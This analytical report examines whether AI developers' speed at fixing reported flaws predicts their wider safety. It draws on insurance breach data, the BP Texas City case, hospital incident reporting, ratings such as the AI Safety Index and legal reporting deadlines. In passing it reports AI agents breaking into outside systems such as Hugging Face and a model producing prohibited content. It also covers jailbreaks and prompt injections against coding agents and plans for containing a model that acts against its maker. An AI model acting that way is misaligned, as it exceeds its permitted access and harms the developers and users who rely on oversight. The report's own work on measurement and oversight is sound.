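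A larger study, Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* (2022), measured patching directly. It matched insurance records for 12,000 organisations with scores from Bitsight, which rates organisations' security from outside. The records covered almost 16,000 company-years between 2018 and 2021, and 2.35% of these had an incident, meaning an attack that led to an insurance claim or notification. The study compared each organisation's scores at the start of a year with incidents during that year. The patching score combines the number of machines with important known flaws and the time the organisation takes to patch them. Of all the scores, it had the strongest correlation with incidents.

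Both companies had a commercial interest in the result. Bitsight sells the ratings, Marsh McLennan sells insurance and advice, and the study recommends that customers use the ratings when they negotiate cover. However, Marsh McLennan ran the analysis without giving Bitsight access to its incident data, and it reported that Bitsight's overall rating predicted incidents less well than four of the rating's components did.

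Other studies also link faster patching to fewer security incidents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of which security measures are associated with fewer incidents in real organisations. Patching speed came second, behind reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach. One of the studies, by the insurer Coalition, found that customers with an unfixed critical flaw were 33% more likely to make a claim. Both of the review's authors have ties to Coalition, and 11 of the 18 studies came from industry. They argue that commercial bias would have favoured products, whereas the evidence favoured routine work that is hard to sell.

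The evidence that quick patching *prevents* breaches is weaker. In *Existing Evidence for the Effectiveness of Prompt Vulnerability Patching*, Maimon searched for experiments or near-experiments published between 2000 and 2016 and found none. According to the 2024 review, few of its studies were designed to show cause. Patching very likely helps, since a patch closes a hole that attackers could use, but how much it helps is uncertain.

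Security problems can also lead to faster responses. *Measuring Security Practices* followed 15,291 computers on a university's residential network for six months in 2018. Compromised machines were no slower to install updates than clean ones, and were faster for some programs, partly because their owners updated sooner after the compromise. Among compromised machines with Chrome browser updates both before and after the compromise, the average delay fell from 18.9 days to 14.2. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues note that firms often invest in security after a breach, so data on firms can show more precautions alongside more attacks.

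An AI developer that has just had an embarrassing incident may respond to vulnerabilities unusually quickly for the next year. That could be a lasting improvement or a temporary burst of effort, and a single year's figures won't show which.

*SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) shows that simple comparisons can even make updates look harmful. The link between security and fewer compromises becomes clear once researchers account for how attractive a target each organisation is and how much it exposes to attackers. Banks, for example, suffer many attacks despite spending heavily on security, because they hold a lot of money.

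None of this evidence directly tests whether a vendor's speed in releasing patches predicts its safety in other respects. An organisation that is slow to install patches puts itself at risk, while a vendor that is slow to write them mostly puts its customers at risk. Because the incentives differ, a company could be good at one and bad at the other. AI developers both install and write patches, and the breach studies are more relevant to how well they protect their own networks than to how quickly they fix flaws in their chatbots.

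### Does quick patching go with other good security?

The best hint that good security practices tend to occur together comes from a finding about ransomware, in which attackers lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The 2024 review *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that 69% of victims that used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication doesn't help anyone restore locked files, so the review suggests that organisations using it also had better security in general, including better ways to recover.

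If that explanation is right, outsiders can use one visible habit to infer others they can't see, and the proxy depends on that inference. Shapefin's *Marsh McLennan research finds cyber incident response planning reduces breach likelihood* reports a similar claim by Marsh McLennan, which links incident response planning to better security behaviour and stronger controls elsewhere. The company has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells advice on cyber risk, but the claim is plausible.

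The breach predictions, however, suggest that the habits are only loosely connected. In Liu and colleagues' study, misconfiguration was the worst predictor when used alone but the most important category when combined with the others. This category would have added little if organisations that cleaned up infections quickly also configured their servers well, so many organisations must have been good at one and bad at the other.

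The review also found that how an organisation carries out a security measure seems to matter more than whether it has the measure. Multi-factor authentication prevented 99% of compromises in a study of individual Microsoft accounts. But when Marsh compared whole organisations, the measure was associated with the smallest reduction in claims of the eleven tested, perhaps because many organisations had introduced it patchily. This supports using response times as an indicator, because they show something about whether a developer's process works, while a bug bounty or a published disclosure policy shows that the developer has one.

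### BP's injury rates

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured at least 170. After an urgent recommendation from the US Chemical Safety Board, BP formed an independent review panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker. *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board* acknowledges that BP paid for the panel and praises the panel's independence.

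The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, found that BP had concentrated on personal safety, which covers accidents such as slips, trips and falls. BP had made significant progress there and its injury rates had improved, but it had neglected process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks of dangerous materials. Its managers took the falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which "created a false sense of confidence". Izundu reported in the *Oil & Gas Journal* that the panel found management had failed to make process safety a core value at any of BP's five US refineries.

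Managers rely on injury rates because minor injuries happen often enough to show a trend, whereas major explosions are too rare to show one. Suppose that a badly run refinery has a 2% chance of a major explosion each year and a well-run one has a 0.5% chance. The badly run refinery would go ten years without an explosion 82% of the time, and the well-run one 95% of the time, so a decade without an explosion is only weak evidence that a refinery is well run.

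AI developers and the people who judge them have a constant supply of reports about ordinary flaws, but a decision that could release a dangerous model comes up only a few times a year and usually ends without visible harm. A developer's own executives could make BP's mistake by taking an excellent security record as evidence that their release decisions are sound.

The parallel with Texas City is inexact because an injury rate counts harm from one kind of hazard, whereas patch latency measures how quickly a company acts on a warning. The closest equivalent at a refinery would be the time BP took to repair faulty safety equipment, which would surely have been a better guide to process safety than the injury rate. Texas City is therefore stronger evidence against judging a developer by its number of security breaches than against judging it by its response to reports.

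It is also a single case, and investigators studied it because the refinery exploded. Refineries with both low injury rates and good process safety don't get this kind of investigation. The case proves that a company with plenty of money and experience can have low injury rates and poor process safety, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board called on BP's senior executives to improve incident reporting and use new indicators of safety performance. Incident reporting has its own problems as an indicator, which hospitals have studied in more detail.

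### What hospital incident reports measure

In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the psychologist James Reason gave the standard account of why some organisations hear about their problems and others don't. He argued that a safe organisation needs an "informed culture", in which the people who run the system know what could make it fail. Much of that knowledge comes from staff who report their own mistakes and near misses, so the organisation needs a reporting culture, in which people are willing to do so.

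Reason thought that organisations could deliberately create this willingness. Staff need confidentiality, an easy way to report, and protection from punishment as far as practicable. The people who collect the reports should be separate from those who can discipline staff. Staff also need quick and useful feedback, because they stop reporting if nothing seems to happen. Alongside this reporting culture, Reason wanted a "just culture", with a clear line between honest mistakes and unacceptable behaviour, and organisations that would act on what they learned.

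On this account, a rise in reports can be good news, because it may mean that staff have become more willing to report problems rather than that more things are going wrong. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tried to find out which explanation fits English hospitals. They used about 400,000 reports from 2011 to calculate the number of reports per 100 admissions at each of 148 hospital trusts (bodies that run one or more hospitals), then compared these rates with other information about the trusts.

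| Compared with a trust's reporting rate | Correlation | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 | No |
| Patients' overall rating of care | 0.09 | No |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | Yes |
| Staff say the trust encourages reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff say it tells them about incidents | 0.23 | Yes |
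| Staff say they hear about resulting changes | 0.20 | Yes |
| Staff say it keeps reports confidential | 0.17 | Yes |
| Staff say it punishes those involved | −0.18 | Yes |
| Staff say it treats those involved fairly | 0.07 | No |

The reporting rate was essentially unrelated to deaths or to how many incidents staff said they had seen. It was higher where staff said the trust encouraged reports, kept them confidential and gave feedback, much as Reason would have predicted. Howell and colleagues concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is.

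The study supports Reason only modestly, though. Even the strongest correlation, 0.26, accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trusts. The study tested nine survey questions, so one or two of the weaker results may be due to chance. According to the abstract, trusts with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but the correlations in the study's tables are too weak to support this.

The lack of a link with deaths may be partly because deaths were measured poorly. The study cites research in which adjusted death rates were only weakly related to the share of deaths that better care could have avoided. Comparing AI developers' response times with another safety score will raise the same difficulty, because a mismatch could come from a flaw in either measure.

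The counts are even harder to interpret because reporting is very incomplete. Earlier research cited by Howell and colleagues found that the English system picked up only about 5% of the harmful errors in patients' records. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 harmful errors a year and staff report 50 of them. If the hospital cuts its errors by a third and staff begin to report 10% of them, the count will rise from 50 to 67 even though the hospital has become much safer.

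Reporting also does little good unless someone acts on the reports. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* points out that the English reporting system had collected millions of reports, yet long-term studies gave little evidence that care had become safer. This supports measuring what an organisation does with reports, as response times do, rather than counting how many it receives.

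For outsiders, a bug bounty meets several of Reason's conditions. It can offer legal protection, a simple way to report and at least some feedback. But the people best placed to notice a dangerous model are usually the developer's employees, whose careers depend on the managers they would be warning. *Organisational reporting and learning systems* describes fear of punishment as a fundamental barrier to reporting in hospitals. Outsiders who report flaws for money have much less to fear, so a developer could handle their reports very well and still discourage its own staff from speaking up. Warnings from staff could also fail to reach managers, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

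### Why eight companies can't settle it

The direct test would be to compare AI developers' response times with separate evidence of how carefully they test and release their systems. None of the breach or hospital studies does this. An outsider could try it using published grades, such as those the AI Safety Index gives leading developers, but the result would prove almost nothing because there are so few of them.

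The usual test asks how large a correlation would have to be before chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. For *n* companies, the threshold is:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

Here *t* is a standard value that depends on the number of companies. For eight companies it is 2.447, so *r* must exceed 2.447 / √(5.988 + 6), or about 0.71. With the 148 hospital trusts, a correlation of 0.17 was enough.

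In a study of eight companies, a correlation would have to be above 0.71 to be statistically significant. That is very large for this kind of research, because response speed would have to account for half the variation in safety scores. If the true correlation were 0.4, which would make response speed a useful indicator, a study of this size would miss it about 85% of the time, and any significant estimate would greatly exaggerate it. A study would need about 47 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and there aren't that many leading AI developers.

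A significant result wouldn't be very informative either. If eight companies gave a correlation of 0.71, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.94. A significant result could also arise by chance if researchers try several comparisons. If they compare response speed with ten unrelated measures of safety, the chance that at least one appears significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

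The safety score might also partly measure vulnerability response. If it gives credit for having a bug bounty, and developers with bounties respond faster, some of the correlation between response speed and the score will come from that credit rather than from safety in other respects.

### Money, size, age and regulation

Money is the most obvious rival explanation for any correlation. A rich developer can hire both good security engineers and good safety researchers, even if the two are otherwise unrelated. For example, four rich developers might fix flaws in 10 or 20 days and score 70 or 80 for safety, with one developer for each combination. Four poor ones might take 60 or 70 days and score 30 or 40, again with one for each combination. Within each group, the faster developers score no higher for safety, but the correlation between slow fixes and low scores across all eight is 0.95, far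 above the threshold.

In this example, someone choosing among all eight developers without knowing their finances would still do well to choose a fast one. But most people want to compare the leading developers, which are all rich here, and they would learn nothing from response speed about those developers' safety in other respects.

Size is harder to deal with because it could hide a real link between quick response and safety as well as create a false one. A large AI developer will probably have more security staff than a small one, but also more products, more attackers and more incidents. The *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* review describes a study of web-hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. In another study, revenue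 was the best predictor of insurance claims.

Older companies have had longer to establish procedures, but they also have more old code to repair. Google had run security teams for years before it released a chatbot, so a good response record may reflect habits from its browser business more than its attitude to AI. Regulation can also affect the correlation. If a law requires developers to report incidents quickly and assess the risks of their models, the developers it covers may get better at both, while companies elsewhere do neither. The correlation would then partly reflect where each developer does business.

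Researchers normally adjust for rival explanations, but eight companies are too few for that. Adjusting for money alone raises the correlation needed for statistical significance from 0.71 to about 0.75. Adjusting for money, size, age and regulation together raises it to 0.95. Only a nearly perfect correlation would pass, and that would be suspicious because both measures are rough.

Following the same developers over several years would help more than comparing them once, since a company's age and home country change slowly or not at all. If a developer got worse at responding to reports and then began to shorten its safety tests, that would be more persuasive evidence of a link than any ranking. The evidence would still come from only a few companies, and a shortage of money could explain both changes.

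### Is a bad record more informative than a good one?

A very poor response record is probably more informative about a developer than a very good one. The insurance data show a similar pattern for breaches. Bitsight's overall rating, which includes patching among many other factors, runs from 300 to above 750, and Marsh McLennan compared the risk of an incident in each rating band with that in the top band.

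| Bitsight rating | Risk compared with the top band |
|---|---|
| 750 and above | 1 |
| 700–750 | 1.1 times |
| 650–700 | 1.5 times |
| 500–650 | 3.2 times |
| 300–500 | 4.8 times |

Good and excellent companies had almost the same risk, while the worst had nearly five times as much. If response records for AI developers work the same way, the difference between a 20-day and a 30-day average would not be worth arguing about, but a developer that leaves serious flaws open for a year would be cause for concern.

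Even companies in the bottom rating band usually had no incident in a given year. The top band's rate must have been below the overall average of 2.35%, so the bottom band's rate was below about 11%. The ratings also concern breaches, so the pattern may not hold for decisions about releasing models.

A more general reason to expect the difference applies when good records are common. In the earlier invented case of careful and careless developers, most were fast, so learning that one was fast couldn't change the estimate much. A slow record was more informative because it was rarer.

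If a standard is so demanding that few developers meet it, meeting it is more informative than missing it. Suppose that half of all developers are careful, and that 20% of careful developers and 5% of careless ones fix every serious flaw within a day. A developer that does so has an 80% chance of being careful, and one that doesn't still has a 46% chance. An exceptionally good record could therefore be strong evidence of care if careless developers found it hard to achieve. Probably no response time meets that condition, because a rich company can hire more engineers to fix flaws faster.

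Piao and colleagues found that missing reporting channels are much rarer among model providers than among AI vendors in general. A missing channel is therefore more surprising in a model developer, which probably knows that outsiders are looking for flaws and has the money to respond to their reports.

Taking a bad record seriously also assumes that developers who make careful release decisions handle reports well, even if some who handle reports well release models carelessly. That seems likely when the same managers are responsible for both. It's less likely when a separate, well-run group tests the models and the security team is short of staff or has just received thousands of AI-written reports. An outsider who finds a terrible response record should therefore try to learn how senior the people who knew about the problem were. If executives knew that serious reports had gone unanswered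 for months and did nothing, the record is evidence about the people who also decide when to release a model.

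## How do ratings and laws use response times, and what would a better measure be?

Hardly anyone who rates or regulates AI developers measures how long the developers take to fix flaws. Ratings mostly record whether a developer has a bug bounty or a plan, and the new laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to officials, not for fixing flaws. A better measure would need dates that the developer doesn't control and data on far more completed fixes than outsiders can see now.

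### What the AI Safety Index counts

The most relevant rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition covers nine companies. Seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators, grouped into six domains, and gave the companies a letter grade in each domain they reviewed. The institute then averaged the grades. Three of the indicators concern how developers respond to flaws and incidents.

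| Indicator | Domain | What reviewers consider | Does it measure speed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounties | Risk assessment (6 indicators) | Scope, rewards, rules and response process | Notes the developer's stated timeline, if it has one |
| Major safety incidents and response | Current harms (9 indicators) | Harm done, openness and corrective action | Gives some dates but calculates no response time |
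| Serious incident reporting | Information sharing (10 indicators) | Commitments, frameworks and track record | Its definition doesn't mention speed |

These indicators probably have little influence on the overall grades. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if they weighted every indicator in a domain equally, the three would make up 1/6 × (1/6 + 1/9 + 1/10), or about 6%, of the total. A company that went from an F to an A on all three would gain 0.25 points on a scale where Anthropic scored 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28. This makes it easier to compare response times with the index, because the two mostly measure different things.

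The evidence on bounties includes a line for how long each company takes to investigate and resolve reports. The entry for both Anthropic and OpenAI is "Not specified". Google promises only to fix bugs in "a sensible timeframe", and Meta's entry gives no repair time. The institute found no public bounty at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

xAI is the only company that has published response times. It says it usually triages a report within about a day and resolves it within about three weeks. These figures date from 2025 and cover only conventional security flaws, because xAI's bug bounty excludes model behaviour. A rating based on published repair times would have ranked xAI first, even though it received a D- for risk assessment and an F overall.

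DeepSeek, which also failed overall, made an even faster fix. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that anyone on the internet could open one of its databases, which held over a million records, including users' chats. DeepSeek had no security contact, so the researchers sent mass emails and guessed at employees' LinkedIn profiles. DeepSeek closed the database within about 30 minutes, much faster than OpenAI's 14-hour repair of its login system, but never replied to the researchers. Closing an open database is easy, though, and a company that is careful about security would have given researchers a way to report the problem.

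The index's evidence on incidents often includes the dates needed to calculate a response time. In January 2026, for example, people were using xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of real people. The company's first public response, on 4 January, blamed the users. On 15 January it announced technical restrictions, but journalists then found that the standalone Grok app could still produce such images. Reviewers could see that the company took 11 days to announce a fix and that the fix was incomplete, but the index has no rule for how much either should affect a grade.

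Some of the evidence on these indicators is unreliable. The index's summary praises Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks, but the detailed evidence describes a programme restricted to privacy and security issues. OpenAI's bounty entry covers a biology contest but omits the public Safety Bug Bounty that the company opened in March. According to Alibaba Cloud's entry, the company can roll back a model worldwide within 12 hours and has tested this. But the entry cites a survey that Alibaba didn't return, so the claim may belong to another company, perhaps Z.ai, which did. Even if corrected, the entry will describe what a company says it can do, not how fast it has responded to a real incident.

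The Future of Life Institute says it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the agent break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in July and August. Those incidents would have been a much better test of incident response than survey answers.

The reviewers' views may also affect the grades. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. This doesn't make their grades wrong, but reviewers with other priorities might weigh the same evidence differently. A measured response time would depend less on who did the grading.

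Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own safety controls. Mistral came last, so the objection is partly self-serving, but it raises a real problem with using response times as a measure. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of customers have copied, so its patch latency would be a poor measure of how long those customers' users remain exposed.

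### Grading plans for a misbehaving model

Guidelight AI Standards, another organisation that grades developers, looked at what five of them had published about containing a model that acts against its maker. A containment plan might say which systems the developer would cut off first and when it would take the model offline completely. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, according to Scott's short news brief *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?* Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, and Guidelight found no evidence that Meta had a plan.

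OpenAI earned its score mostly for pausing work after its agents broke into Hugging Face and then describing the steps it took. That is better evidence than a written promise, but a developer can get this kind of credit only after something has gone wrong, so a company with good monitoring and no incidents would have nothing similar to show.

Anthropic came first in the AI Safety Index but joint last or nearly last in Guidelight's assessment. The results are compatible because the index covers a wide range of safety practices, while Guidelight's assessment covers one kind of document. Still, they show that a high overall grade may reveal little about what a developer would do in an emergency.

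A developer may also have a good plan that it hasn't published. OpenAI, for instance, told the Future of Life Institute that it has formal incident plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call, but did not release them. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former OpenAI safety researcher, says that a developer without a public plan is "winging it". His suspicion is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell whether such a developer has an unpublished plan or none at all.

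Developers have a legal reason to be vague. Scott relays a lawyer's warning, given to the news site TechCrunch, that a company that makes a very specific promise and then breaks it could face a claim of deceptive marketing. A developer that promises to fix critical flaws within 30 days therefore takes on a risk that its rivals avoid by promising to act "promptly". Developers could avoid much of this risk by publishing their past response times, because an accurate record isn't a promise about future performance.

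Vague wording is also common in developers' other safety documents. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks in which developers explain how they will manage severe risks. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Response time can't be measured if a framework doesn't say what should trigger a response.

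### Legal deadlines are for notification

Four sets of rules impose, or will soon impose, deadlines for developers to report incidents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in Europe, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models. The table gives the main terms as originally adopted.

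| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Attackers are using a flaw in a product, or a severe incident affects its security | Early warning in 24 hours and details in 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or a month after the details for an incident | National cyber-response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Affected users get a warning; the reports stay with officials |
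| EU code of practice | Serious incident involving a model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No duty to publish the report |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
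| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incident | 72 hours | State authorities | No duty to publish individual reports |

All four measure only the time taken to notify officials. In the invented case of the coding assistant, the developer took 59 days to fix a flaw that could expose users' files. None of these deadlines would have applied as long as no attacker used the flaw and nobody was harmed. The same is true of most flaws that well-meaning researchers report.

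The deadlines also start when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so they leave out detection lag. Anthropic noticed its earliest break-ins on 24 July 2026, at least 85 days after the first one began. Under a 15-day rule it would have had until 8 August to report them. It would have met the deadline comfortably, and the official record would have shown a prompt report. (It's uncertain which of the 2026 break-ins legally counted as reportable, since most of these rules require serious harm or a serious risk of it.)

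A rule like this gives a developer little reason to look for incidents, because the clock doesn't start if the developer never searches its records. Regulators could argue that a company should have known earlier, for example by citing the internal warnings at OpenAI in May and June, but they would need the company's internal records to do so. One solution is to require monitoring as well as reporting. Scott reports that OpenAI, which opposed SB 53 in 2025, now wants California to add monitoring requirements for models in training.

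The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to covering repair. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a fix becomes available, so officials will learn when the manufacturer released the fix. From December 2027, the act will also require manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities "without delay", though it doesn't set a number of days. It is likely to cover coding tools that people install on their own computers, but it may not cover chatbots used only through a website.

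Other legal provisions encourage good practice without addressing how quickly developers respond. The EU code mentions bug bounties as one way to monitor a model after release. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer could follow all of these provisions and still take a year to fix a serious flaw.

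Confidentiality makes the legal deadlines even less useful to outsiders, because an anonymised yearly summary can't show whether one developer detects incidents faster than another. There are good reasons to keep reports confidential, since they may describe flaws that attackers could still use, and companies may be more candid if they know that competitors won't read them. But after a delay of, say, six months, officials could publish when each incident started, when the developer noticed it and when the developer reported it, while revealing very little to attackers.

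Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### A clock the developer doesn't control

A shared reporting system could record when a developer received a report, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's own start date. FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues built, already provides part of such a system by letting someone send one report about a flaw to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once.

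The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it shows only the questions relevant to the kind of flaw being reported. The form has six required fields and up to 30 in all. The system then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests where to send it based on the models named in the report.

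This would be a large improvement on the existing channels. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on five models has to find and fill in five forms, and may reasonably give up after the first. Only 3 of the 12 systems in their survey allow anonymous reports.

FLARE-AI doesn't keep reports, so it can't currently prove when anyone sent one. It was designed this way because a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. The simplest fix would be to send a copy of each report to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which already handles confidential reports and could record the date.

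Instead of storing the report, the system could publish a cryptographic hash of it with the date. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. It reveals nothing about the flaw. When the finder publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the report existed on that date. The developer's system would also have to return an automatic signed receipt, because the hash doesn't prove that the developer received the report.

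Deciding when to stop the clock is harder, because the developer may have blocked only the reported example. The reporter or the coordinator would need to repeat the attack on the new version and record how often it still worked. For a model, the record should also list which versions received the fix, because fixing only the newest model leaves users of older ones with the old behaviour. Scott describes an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, that produced explicit content against the company's own rules in response to 10 out of 10 direct requests. It was still receiving about 1.17 million requests a day in August.

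Sending the same report to several developers at the same time would also make comparisons much fairer. Anthropic and Google received reports of Guan's attack on coding agents in October 2025, but GitHub received one only in February 2026, and each company's report described the attack somewhat differently. With a shared report, differences in response would depend less on when the report arrived and how good it was, though they could still reflect differences between the products.

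Developers might object that a public clock would lead them to put timed reports ahead of more serious ones, as some vendors have done with Project Zero's deadlines. Confidentiality terms are a more immediate obstacle. Anthropic asks researchers not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it agrees, so publishing a hash next to the company's name might break its rules. Leaving the name out until the report becomes public would probably solve this, but it would be simpler for developers to allow named hashes in their terms.

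Longpre and colleagues describe FLARE-AI as a tool for coordination, not legal compliance, and it doesn't format reports for regulators. They designed it for others to extend, and several organisations that would receive its reports already pass information to the authorities.

### What a better measure would include

A developer may ignore a report or fail to notice a break-in for three months, and no single number can cover both failures. The following six measures would cover most of what outsiders need to know about a developer's response.

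| Measure | Main cost | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curves for each level of severity | Keeping dated records of every report, including rejected ones | Attackers would learn how long flaws stay open |
| Share of fixes reopened | Repeating old attacks on new versions | No fix for a model is ever complete |
| By-design closures: share that outsiders review, and share they dispute | Paying experts and giving them access to confidential reports | Outsiders don't understand the product |
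| Advisory rate: share of fixes for flaws affecting users that come with a public notice | Writing and checking the notices | Users of a hosted product have nothing to install |
| Detection lag, with a description of what the developer searched | Monitoring systems and searching old records | Developers that search will look worse |
| Response to test reports from an independent body | Finding and documenting real flaws | The tests waste busy security staff's time |

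A developer could publish the survival curves now, since it must already have most of the dates. The worry that this would help attackers isn't very convincing if the curves group flaws by severity and not by product, because an attacker who learns that 20% of medium-severity flaws stay open for six months still has to find one. For reports about model behaviour, the developer would have to choose an end point, such as cutting the success rate of the whole class of attacks below 2%, and keep using it.

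That choice would also deal with most of the objection to counting reopened fixes. If the developer says in advance that a flaw is closed when attacks succeed less than 2% of the time, it doesn't have to reopen the report when one attempt in 500 succeeds. It should reopen the report if the rate rises to 10% in the next model, and keep counting the response time from the original date.

Outsiders can judge a developer's by-design closures from a random sample. Suppose a developer closes 400 reports this way in a year, and independent experts review a random 50 and disagree with 10 of the decisions. The best estimate is that 20% of the closures were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 33%, or between 45 and 130 reports. That is imprecise, but good enough to distinguish a developer that occasionally misjudges a report from one that uses these closures to clear its backlog.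 The experts should hear the developer's reasons before they decide, which answers the complaint that they don't know the product.

Outsiders would need inside access to review closures or to check the advisory rate for a hosted product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits in which independent experts use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. A review of 50 closed reports would fall near the lowest level, while confirming that a developer hasn't left incidents out of its detection-lag figures would require a level closer to the highest.

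Users of a hosted product have nothing to install, but those whose data may have leaked still need an advisory. A developer could reasonably leave out flaws that could not have affected anyone, as long as an auditor could check how it decided.

Developers should report each detection-lag figure with the number of records they searched, the period those records cover and the search method, so that searching doesn't count against them.

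### Sending test reports

Test reports are the most direct way to find out how a developer treats people it has no special reason to please. An independent body would find real flaws and report them through the ordinary channels, under names the developer didn't recognise. It could then record how long the developer took to send a reply from a person, decide what to do and repair the flaw. It could also send some similar reports under a well-known researcher's name to check whether the developer answers those faster.

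The flaws would have to be real. Inventing them would waste security staff's time at a point when many teams already receive more AI-written reports than they can check. Prompt injections are the most practical choice, because the same attack often works on several companies' products. If each one took two weeks to find and document, 20 attacks would take 40 weeks of work and could supply up to 100 reports across five developers. (Both the two weeks and the number of attacks are guesses for the sake of illustration.)

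Twenty reports would be enough to reveal serious neglect. If a developer ignored half of them, the problem would be obvious without a statistical test. If it replied to all 20 within a week, we could reasonably conclude with 95% confidence that the developer leaves no more than about 14% of such reports waiting longer than a week.

Developers could still game these tests by working out which reports came from the testers, so the testing body would need to keep its schedule secret and regularly change its methods and the names it uses. It should also tell a senior person at each company that tests will happen at some point in the year, so that nobody mistakes them for an attack. If that person warned the security team, the team might respond better to every report for a year, which would spoil the measurement but be fairly good for users.

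It isn't obvious who should run this. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry standards body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in an essay, using as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could send test reports cheaply because it would already have expert staff. But the companies it tested would presumably have a say in how it worked, so it would need secure funding and the right to publish results they disliked. A university or a coordination centre such as CERT/CC would be more independent but have less money.

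### How many fixes would a fair comparison need?

Telling a fast developer from a slightly slower one takes far more data than any outsider has. Suppose that one developer's median repair time is really 20 days and another's is 30. The number of completed fixes needed to detect the difference is approximately:

d = 4(a + b)² / (ln h)²

Here *h* is the hazard ratio, or how many times as likely the faster developer is to fix a still-open flaw on any given day. If each developer's daily chance of fixing an open flaw stays constant, repair times follow an exponential distribution and *h* equals the ratio of the medians, 30/20 = 1.5. For a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, *a* is 1.96 and *b* is 0.84. With equal groups, *d* is 4 × 2.80² / 0.405², or about 191 fixes in all, roughly 96 for each developer.

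The number needed falls quickly for larger differences and rises steeply for smaller ones.

| Median repair times (days) | Hazard ratio | Completed fixes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 60 | 3 | 27 |
| 20 and 40 | 2 | 66 |
| 20 and 30 | 1.5 | 191 |
| 20 and 24 | 1.2 | 945 |

Only completed fixes count towards these totals, although reports that are still open also affect the result. If a fifth of the reports were still open at the time of the count, a comparison of 20 and 30 days would need about 239 reports to yield 191 fixes.

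Project Zero's three years of data include 84 fixed flaws from Apple and 80 from Microsoft, so even that unusually good record would be too small to test this difference reliably. Only four of the public cases involving AI developers in 2025 and 2026 have dates for both the report and some kind of fix.

Comparing more developers requires more fixes from each one. Five developers make ten pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level would fairly often find a difference where none exists. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests corrects for this but raises the number of fixes needed to about 162 per developer, or 810 in all. Comparing each severity level separately would multiply the total again, although a combined analysis could avoid this if one developer were faster by about the same ratio at every level.

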